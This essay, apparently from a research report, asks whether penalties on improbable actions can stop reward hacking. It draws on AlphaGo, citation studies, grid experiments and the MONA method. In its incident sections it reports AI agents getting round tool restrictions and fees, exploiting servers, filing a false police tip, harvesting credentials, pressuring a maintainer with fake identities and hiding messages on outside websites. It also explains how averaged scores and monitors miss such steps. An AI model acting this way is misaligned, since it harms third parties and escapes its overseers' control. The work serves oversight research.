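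Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit in a book of common hints, but Gowers would count it as more because most experts thought a counterexample unlikely. If they gave it a probability of one in 50, the hint would be worth 5.6 bits. Gowers still thinks the full series for this proof is fairly short. If it came to 20 bits, or 14 nats, a budget of 20 nats would permit the proof unless the policy had already used too much of it on changes of style.

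The proof does take one unusual step, which is to use number systems of ever-increasing degree, a measure of their complexity. Jacob Tsimerman had considered this while looking for a counterexample, but found the idea intimidating and made no progress. Will Sawin explains that the natural calculation with any fixed number system gives the same result as Erdős's original construction, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Tsimerman says nothing in the finished proof is all that surprising, but warns that completed proofs tend to look obvious. A strict enough floor could have blocked the step to ever-increasing degrees.

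How rare the idea is also depends on whether it is compared with human or model behaviour. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave the same problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, using software that carried partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds, Gemini had independently reached the central design of OpenAI's solution in its draft. An approach that human mathematicians missed for 80 years may not be especially rare for a language model that can keep trying, so a penalty based on human behaviour could forbid it even if a penalty based on a model allowed it.

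It is too early to say how ordinary the steps were in the greatest of these results, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026. In the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker statement, but "completely different ingredients" at first glance in the full proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) shows that the proof combines established tools with chains of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Rubinstein's working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists the published results it relies on.

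The proof has about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, so its length would be a problem for a KL budget whatever the lines contained. If each line had ten tokens and the policy diverged from the reference by just 0.0001 nats per token, the total divergence would be 17,000 nats.

These cases show that valuable new combinations exist, but not what share of new combinations are valuable. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, warns that people announce AI's successes and not its failures. He points to a more controlled test, First Proof, whose second batch had ten research problems with unpublished solutions. For seven of them, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution. These results give a success rate, but they don't show whether the successful attempts were more or less unusual than the failures.

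### One strange move

Sometimes the valuable novelty is in a single step. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Go player Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo included a model of how people play. According to Google, the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was 1 in 10,000.

The move had a surprisal of 9.2 nats. A probability floor of 0.01, or even 0.001, would have forbidden it. A budget of 10 nats for the whole game would have allowed it, but only if AlphaGo had played nearly all its other moves as a human would. Averaged over 100 moves, the 9.2 nats come to just 0.09 nats per move.

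Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat, also had a probability of 1 in 10,000. People play improbable moves more often than you would expect from this figure, because there are so many of them. Suppose 200 of the legal moves in a typical position each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. A person would then play one of them on 2% of moves, and 87% of players would do so at least once in 100 moves. A floor of 0.001 would therefore reject most human play.

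Most of those moves would presumably be mistakes. AlphaGo distinguished move 37 from the mistakes by searching possible continuations and using a second network to estimate who would win. The human-play model's probability for the move did not include that information.

### Unusual combinations in science

Two studies of individual successes can't show how novelty and value relate in general, but research on scientific papers covers millions of cases. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million articles to see which journals each one cited together. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) explains that the calculation compares how often papers cite both journals in a pair with how often they would in a randomly rearranged citation network. The difference, in standard deviations, is the pair's z-score, which is positive for conventional pairs and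 negative for atypical ones.

An article with 30 references has 435 pairs of references. The median pair score measures how conventional the article is overall, and the 10th percentile measures how unusual its strangest pairs are. *Co-citations in context* (2019) reports Uzzi and colleagues' finding that articles combining high conventionality with some very unusual pairs were twice as likely as average to be highly cited. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) quotes their description of the successful papers as having "an injection of novelty" in otherwise familiar work.

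A check that scored each reference separately would pass these papers, because the cited journals can all be common. A check on the average pair would probably pass them too, but requiring a minimum naturalness score for every pair would reject them.

Later tests support the finding but make it less general. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reproduced the pattern with a different database, although the advantage of such papers has declined since the 1960s. Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans also reproduced the overall trend in 2014, but papers that were both conventional and novel had the highest chance of success in only 64.4% of the 243 fields they analyzed. Three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations, so citing a general science journal can make a paper look unusual even if it doesn't combine distant ideas.

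Novelty may also make outcomes more variable without making them better on average. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) describes work by Paula Stephan and colleagues in which highly novel papers were more likely to be either heavily cited or ignored. This suggests that rarity is a better guide to how uncertain a result is than to whether it is good. It does not show that unusual research is harmless, because citations measure attention rather than safety.

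### A test with three policies

A penalty might still work if harmful departures from the reference were consistently larger than useful ones. Opryshko and colleagues tested this in June 2026, partly in response to the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues.

They used four small grid environments:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but can earn a false bonus of 5 by repeatedly pressing a particular cell.
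- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a cell that the agent should avoid, but the agent loses reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks appear more valuable than diamonds.

In each environment they trained three policies. The frozen policy learned in a version without the exploit and then stopped learning. The hacking policy learned from the flawed reward, and the good policy learned from the true reward. They then calculated a penalized score for each:

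F = J − λD

Here J is the policy's average observed reward, D is the divergence of its occupancy measure from the frozen policy's, and λ is the penalty weight. They asked whether any positive λ would rank the good policy above the other two.

With F, G and H for the frozen, good and hacking policies, λ must be below (J_G − J_F) / D_G, or the frozen policy wins. If the hack is further from the frozen policy than the good policy is, λ must also be above (J_H − J_G) / (D_H − D_G), or the hack wins. Both conditions can hold only if

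(J_G − J_F) / D_G > (J_H − J_F) / D_H

The good policy has to gain more observed reward per unit of divergence than the hack does. Suppose the frozen, good and hacking policies earn observed rewards of 1, 2 and 5, and the good policy's divergence is 1. The hack's divergence then has to exceed 4. If it is only 2, no λ produces the required ranking, because λ would have to be both below 1 and above 3.

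The table shows how often a suitable λ existed over ten training runs in each environment. The researchers had trained networks that estimate the value of each action, so they tried two ways of turning those values into policies. "Softmax" chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its value, and "mostly greedy" takes the highest-valued action 95% of the time and acts at random the other 5%.

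| Policy type and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable weight existed in 42 of the 160 cases. In Rocks and Diamonds it never did.

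The test made success easier by allowing each run its own λ, even though a weight that worked for one run might fail for the next. But it compared only three finished policies. Training with the penalty could have found a fourth that made some of the good policy's improvements without hacking, so a failure here doesn't prove that penalized training would fail. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers constructed the policies. In Box Moving, the success rate with the chi-squared penalty rose from 0% to 60% when they switched from softmax to mostly greedy policies. The environments are also small, and their designers added the exploits deliberately.

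### Rarity is not harm

The same difficulty arises outside these grids. Exporting the customer list, the last step of the earlier theft, had a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference. AlphaGo's move 37 had the same probability under the human-play model, so any per-step floor that forbids the export also forbids the move.

If the reference follows a harmful plan and a beneficial plan equally often, and a policy is also equally likely to follow either, a score that depends only on these probabilities must treat the plans alike. This is true whether the plans differ in one step, in how they combine many steps, or in which situations they reach. A more accurate reference can't help, because the plans really are equally likely.

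Rarity can still be a useful warning. Most strings that a language model would almost never write are gibberish, and most improbable moves in Go are probably bad. A penalty on rarity is justified if harmful plans are common enough among rare ones to warrant blocking them all. If a harmful plan does 100 times as much damage as a good one does good, the penalty is worthwhile unless more than 99% of the rare plans are good. That proportion can't be determined from the mathematical successes of 2026, partly because people mostly hear about successes and partly because a wrong proof does little harm.

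### Pessimism instead of a flat penalty

One reply on alignment forums is that a system should penalize uncertainty about a plan's value, not the plan's rarity. It could estimate each plan's value, subtract several standard deviations and choose the plan with the highest resulting score. A strange plan would start with a large penalty, which would shrink as evidence accumulated.

Suppose a new plan has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting five standard deviations gives −5, so the system rejects the plan and does nothing. If 25 independent small trials leave the estimate at 10 but reduce the standard deviation to 0.6, the score rises to 7 and the system can go ahead. The trials would not change a flat naturalness penalty unless someone updated the reference.

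Mathematics suits this approach well. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample with a proof assistant on the day it was announced. It was still as unusual as before, but there was no longer any doubt that it worked, so a rule based on uncertainty would then accept it.

A crude version of pessimism can be as restrictive as a flat penalty, though. In Box Moving, Opryshko and colleagues discarded every experience whose reward differed too much from the agent's prediction. The agent never reached the best performance, because some of the discarded experiences contained useful information.

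Their own method examines surprising experiences instead of discarding them. It makes two copies of the agent, trains one with the new experience and one without, and estimates how much reward each would earn. The agent learns from the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the estimate. Across the four grids and three simulated robots, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. So in these tests, judging a surprising experience by its consequences worked better than rejecting it for being surprising.

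However, the method needs an accurate way to judge plans. In Tomato Watering, it prevented hacking only when the researchers gave it a model of the environment that stayed accurate despite the bucket. They also acknowledge that it would accept an exploit that the agent already estimated to be valuable. Uncertainty estimates can fail in a similar way, as in the robotics experiments where a model's confidence became highest in the situations it had learned least about. Some plans also can't be tested safely on a small scale.

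The effect of pessimism also depends on what the agent is uncertain about. The agent that exports a customer list may be quite sure that the export will succeed and earn its reward. If its uncertainty covers only the measured reward, pessimism subtracts almost nothing, while a rarity penalty would still lower the plan's score. Pessimism would stop the theft only if the system were also uncertain whether the reward captured everything its designers cared about. The pessimistic imitator described earlier avoids modeling those wishes by being cautious about what trusted people would do, but that again restricts plans that people would never think of.

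## Which risks show at which scale

Any naturalness penalty will block some good plans, so it is worth using mainly where it also catches harm. It can only do so if the unit it scores is large enough to contain the harm. If the unit is much larger than necessary, ordinary steps can make the harm's effect on the score too small to notice.

### From a token to many sessions

| Risk | Smallest unit that shows it | What goes wrong at other scales |
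|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | Token | A long fluent response dilutes a short garbled passage |
| One irreversible action, such as deleting a database | Step | The tokens of the command may all be ordinary, and an average over the trajectory dilutes the action |
| Exploiting a reward model | Response | Every sentence can be fluent |
| Multi-step reward hacking and slow gathering of access | Trajectory | Each step can be acceptable by itself |
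| Effects spread over many sessions | A collection of trajectories | Each session stays within its limit |

These boundaries depend on context. Deleting a folder is routine if the user asked for it but alarming if the user asked for a summary of its contents. A per-step score can distinguish these cases only if the prefix still includes the request.

A reward model scores complete responses, so a response is the smallest unit that can exploit it. But a single response may not reveal that a policy has learned to do this. Suppose a reference model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion 60% of the time, and a trained policy does so 95% of the time because agreement gets higher ratings. Each agreeing answer is ordinary under the reference model, with a surprisal of 0.51 nats, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.33 nats per response.

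In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. By this definition, no single step contains the whole hack. They expect it to be harder to detect than a single-step hack, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones and lead to situations that people don't understand. Similarly, an agent gathering access may read a file, find a password in it and log in somewhere, with each action making the next one possible.

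### Why an average hides the irreversible action

Averaging surprisal over a whole run dilutes a single unusual step, as described earlier. If ordinary steps average 2 nats and a database deletion scores 12, the deletion raises the mean by 0.12 nats in an 82-step run but by only 0.005 nats in a 2,000-step run.

The chance that a run contains such an action grows with length. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found in its monitoring that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each step were an independent completion, 0.8% of 82-step runs and 18% of 2,000-step runs would include at least one circumvention. The average over a longer run is also less likely to show the bad step.

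METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It fits a curve to each agent's results to predict how the agent's success depends on task length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In METR's original data, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). The January 2026 version of the task set includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

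Human hours don't convert directly into steps, because one command can do an hour's work and a minor correction can take ten commands. The longest average run length in Mehta's coding experiments was about 82 steps. If step counts rose in proportion to METR's time horizons, such runs would reach about 2,900 steps in three years.

A score for the complete trajectory also arrives too late to prevent an irreversible action. Software can keep a running total as the agent works, but it still has to score each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks actions this way for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also runs monitors over finished transcripts, which can find longer patterns but can't undo the actions.

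### The October 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides real cases to compare with these categories. The models had:

- exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites
- worked around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web tool.

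Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It withheld some details to protect the organizations involved, so outsiders can't easily tell exactly how unusual each step was.

The clearest single-step example was Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect. The instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

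Opening the page and filling in a form were routine for this task. All the harm came from submitting false information to the police, so a check on that action could have prevented it. Whether a naturalness penalty would have prevented it depends on whose behavior the penalty uses as a reference. People very rarely invent homicide tips, but software testers often fill forms with made-up text, and Anthropic thought the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic found the July 18 submission on September 28, which shows how slow a search through finished runs can be.

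In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before submitting a form. It submitted the form several times because it predicted that a confirmation page would follow. Clicking "submit" is one of the most common actions on the web, and only the earlier instruction made it wrong here. In a third case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Submitting the practice copy might have been ordinary. The unusual step may have been moving to the real site, but the published account doesn't make clear how that happened.

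The sequence matters more in the two cases involving paid data. In one, Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in a file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, then used them to query the map's server. In the other, it used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying. Programmers often read such files and query servers, so a reference built from their work might rate both steps as ordinary, although together they avoided a fee. If the reference also reflected respect for the fee, it might rate the query itself as unusual.

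Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in an analysis tool on a university's website, found a flaw in a script on the server and exploited it to finish the calculation. Running commands on someone else's server without permission is a serious step in itself, and a human analyst would probably report the error or give up. But Mythos Preview had first examined the script, and as with other unnatural beginnings, a reference model trained on security research might assign the exploit a high probability after that prefix.

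Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The smallest unit that shows persistence is often a pair of steps, the blocked attempt and the workaround. For example, creating a short link is not a warning sign by itself, but it is one just after a tool has refused a request. A step score can detect this if its context includes the refusal, and so could a score over a short window. None of the cases clearly needs a score for the whole trajectory.

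Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's new safeguards blocked every reported case in Anthropic's testing. The result fits the idea that each case contained at least one recognizable action. It is weaker evidence about future incidents, since Anthropic already knew about these cases.

### Runs that fit the task but not the target

More serious incidents earlier in the year are harder to classify by scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four occurred during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

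In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that it tried eight times to leave the exercise, failed, and looked for another way to finish. It then found someone else's machine, discovered a password there, gained administrator access and collected more credentials. It considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party.

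This is gathering access step by step, and a reference for ordinary office work would assign the whole trajectory an extremely low probability. But the task was a hacking exercise, and a reference given the same instructions would probably collect passwords too, so even a perfect estimate of the trajectory's probability might not have triggered a warning. The problem was who owned the machine, and the penalty could detect that only if the reference took account of evidence that the machine was real.

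A separate incident gives a rough measure of a single decision. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In one, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed that run from a particular point. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models.

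If the model with the 13% rate were the reference, starting the attack would have a surprisal of 2.04 nats, and Mythos 5's KL divergence from it at that decision would be 1.26 nats. A probability floor of 0.01 would allow the attack. The divergence would be 3.4 nats if the reference's rate were 1% and infinite if it were 0%, although a limited number of replays can't establish a rate of exactly zero. The result depends much more on which model is the reference than on whether the score covers one step or the whole run.

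### Effects beyond one trajectory

A per-trajectory budget resets every session. Suppose the purchasing agent that favours one conglomerate 60% of the time places one order per session. Each session contributes 0.02 nats, so a limit of 10 nats per session would never stop the agent, although the total reaches 20 nats after 1,000 sessions. A single budget for the whole deployment would stop it, but harmless habits in every session would also count towards that budget.

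Several agents can also divide a plan among themselves. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that investigators found OpenAI agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate. If one agent leaves a message and another acts on it, neither transcript contains the whole plan. An auditor has to connect the two, perhaps by tracking the outside systems that both agents changed.

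This takes a lot of work because there are so many transcripts. Anthropic searched about 481 million of them for incidents like the four above. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A novelty test that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary runs would have produced about 4.8 million false alarms, and comparing transcripts with one another would have added to the work.

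Training can also spread an effect from one kind of task to another. @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report, describes how Anthropic reviewed its training environments and found reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults in more than 10% of them. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed or had produced reward hacking. In later simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and alter its own reward function. It hadn't shown comparable behaviour before this training. A penalty on long agent runs may therefore address a problem that began with smaller hacks in other tasks.

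### Approving each step with MONA

Instead of measuring how unusual a trajectory is, engineers can remove the reward for planning one that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action aₜ that maximizes

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. MONA trains it to maximize only

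rₜ + approval of aₜ

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without observing the action's consequences. An agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only because each step seems useful to the overseer.

This cuts the link between an early action and the reward it makes possible later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the resulting state and the reward and approval for that action. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards. Ignoring later steps is a weakness in KL penalties added to the loss, but it helps here because an early choice gets no credit for a later hack.

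"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" tests its training method in three environments. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct but wasn't told to check whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, often with the same answer, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. This held over ten training runs of each method.

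In the second environment, the agent first summarized a loan application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality in the summary without mentioning it, and changing only the nationality in an application often changed the decision. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without that information.

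The third was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, after which a camera ends the episode. But each box earns a reward, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The researchers varied how many steps of future reward the agent could optimize for. With a short horizon it pushed in one box, and with a long one it learned to block the camera.

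The researchers also added random noise to the approval. With a very short horizon, the agent then became incompetent because it relied too heavily on the noisy approval. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that a horizon of roughly five to 15 steps still gave good behaviour. A useful horizon can therefore lie between a single step and a whole trajectory, but the range depends on how many steps a hack needs before it is rewarded. Engineers won't know that number in advance for a hack they haven't thought of.

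In the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the decision. The agent learned to influence that copy through its summary, and the hacking returned. They therefore recommend basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its results.

### What MONA gives up

MONA can't prevent a harmful action that earns high approval immediately. In the programming task, agents sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty on long programs. They advise making steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, but a step such as deleting a database may be impossible to divide.

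Filan also asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, since they were correct and should have earned full marks. Lindner answered that nothing in the training pushed the agent towards them, and that the rating model probably rated more thorough tests slightly higher. The researchers hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. More generally, Lindner expects the early steps of a hack to look odd to a human, who will then rate them lower than normal work.

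This resembles Arbital's assumption that a dangerous plan contains a strange step, but MONA requires only that the overseer not prefer that step to a normal one, even if they don't recognize it as dangerous. Filan raised Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer has to imagine where a step will lead and can be wrong. For example, an overseer might approve the opening of a book because it seems likely to sell, without realizing that the book will turn into propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

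MONA can also miss small, repeated departures. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin saves money on every dose, so underdosing is worthwhile even without a future reward. MONA would prevent this only if the overseer noticed the shortfall in individual doses or tracked the patient's glucose. It protects best against plans whose early steps reduce immediate reward in exchange for a later gain.

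MONA's main drawback is that it misses good plans that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because experts didn't see its value when AlphaGo played it. With perfect approval, MONA would find the best policy. If approval reflects the value of each action when an expert takes over afterwards, MONA does at least as well as copying that expert. But it will usually get less measured reward than ordinary training. The researchers didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for them.

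They also found no general guarantee that a shorter horizon is safer. In one small example, an agent that considers one step earns 91 points while an agent that considers two earns −91, so lengthening the horizon doesn't always increase reward. A short-sighted agent can also begin a long hack by accident, if its first steps happen to look good for other reasons. A fourth experiment, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

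Farquhar and colleagues chose approval over KL penalties partly because distance from a starting policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous the new policy is or how hard it is to supervise. Approval depends on whether a step is useful, so an unusual but sensible step can pass. But someone has to judge every kind of step, whereas a reference model can supply probabilities automatically.

### Combining limits at different scales

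No single scale covers all the risks, so an obvious approach is to combine a cap on each step with a budget for the whole run. Suppose the cap is 5 nats of KL divergence per action and the budget is 20 nats per run. The table applies these limits to policies from earlier examples. Its last column gives the KL divergence between summaries of the runs, assuming each summary records the important events but not their wording.

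| Policy | Largest single step | Whole trajectory | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight change of style over 20,000 tokens | 0.01 nats | 200 nats | About 0 |
| Always sends out the customer list | 10 nats | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| Always creates the guest account, pauses the log and exports the list | 9.2 nats | 13.8 nats | 13.8 nats |
| Always buys from one conglomerate, over 1,000 orders | 0.69 nats | 693 nats | 693 nats if it counts orders by owner, otherwise 0 |
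| Buys from it 55% of the time | 0.005 nats | 5 nats | 5 nats if it counts orders by owner, otherwise 0 |

The per-step cap is needed to block both thefts of the customer list, and the whole-trajectory budget is needed to block the policy that always favours the conglomerate. Together they still allow the 55% lean, but they block the harmless change of style and would have blocked AlphaGo's move 37, at 9.2 nats.

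The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues, described earlier, combined limits at two scales, but neither tested whether the combination stops harmful plans.

Scoring messages or subgoals could measure divergence at scales between a token and a trajectory. A 200-token message that diverges by 0.05 nats per token diverges by 10 nats in total, so it would pass a cap of 1 nat per token but fail a cap of 5 nats per message. That divergence might only reflect a change of tone, though. A score for the kind of action, such as "asks a colleague for access", would exclude tone and compare the decision with the reference's. Engineers would have to choose the categories well, as the earlier example of refunds showed.

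People discussing the silent-teacher experiment on alignment forums have suggested requiring output to look normal at every scale, from individual tokens to a high-level summary. The idea comes from image recognition, where combining several resolutions makes a classifier harder to fool. A teacher who answers every remark with silence might stay within a KL limit because the reference model overestimates the probability of silence, but "the teacher never replied" would stand out in a summary.

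With a perfect reference, a limit on total KL also limits the KL of any summary, because discarding information can't increase the divergence. A separate summary score is still useful because its limit can be much tighter. Engineers could allow 200 nats for wording over a long answer and only 5 for the events in the summary. This would permit the change of style and block both thefts, which a single limit on total KL can't do.

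It could also help when the reference model is wrong, if summaries of real human runs replace the summaries of that model's output. Comparing broad events takes far fewer runs than comparing exact trajectories, but the limits on estimating rare events still apply.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this proposal for language-model agents. The forum discussion left open whether the summary of a strange run would be measurably improbable or only seem odd to a reader. Training against a summary score, like training against any other rough score, also creates pressure to exploit errors, in this case the summarizer's.

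The closest example in practice is from Anthropic, which combines a classifier for single actions with monitors for complete transcripts. Both flag misconduct rather than rarity, so they don't have to treat a new proof and a new theft alike. But they depend on someone having described the misconduct well enough for a model to recognize it, and naturalness penalties are supposed to help with cases nobody has described.
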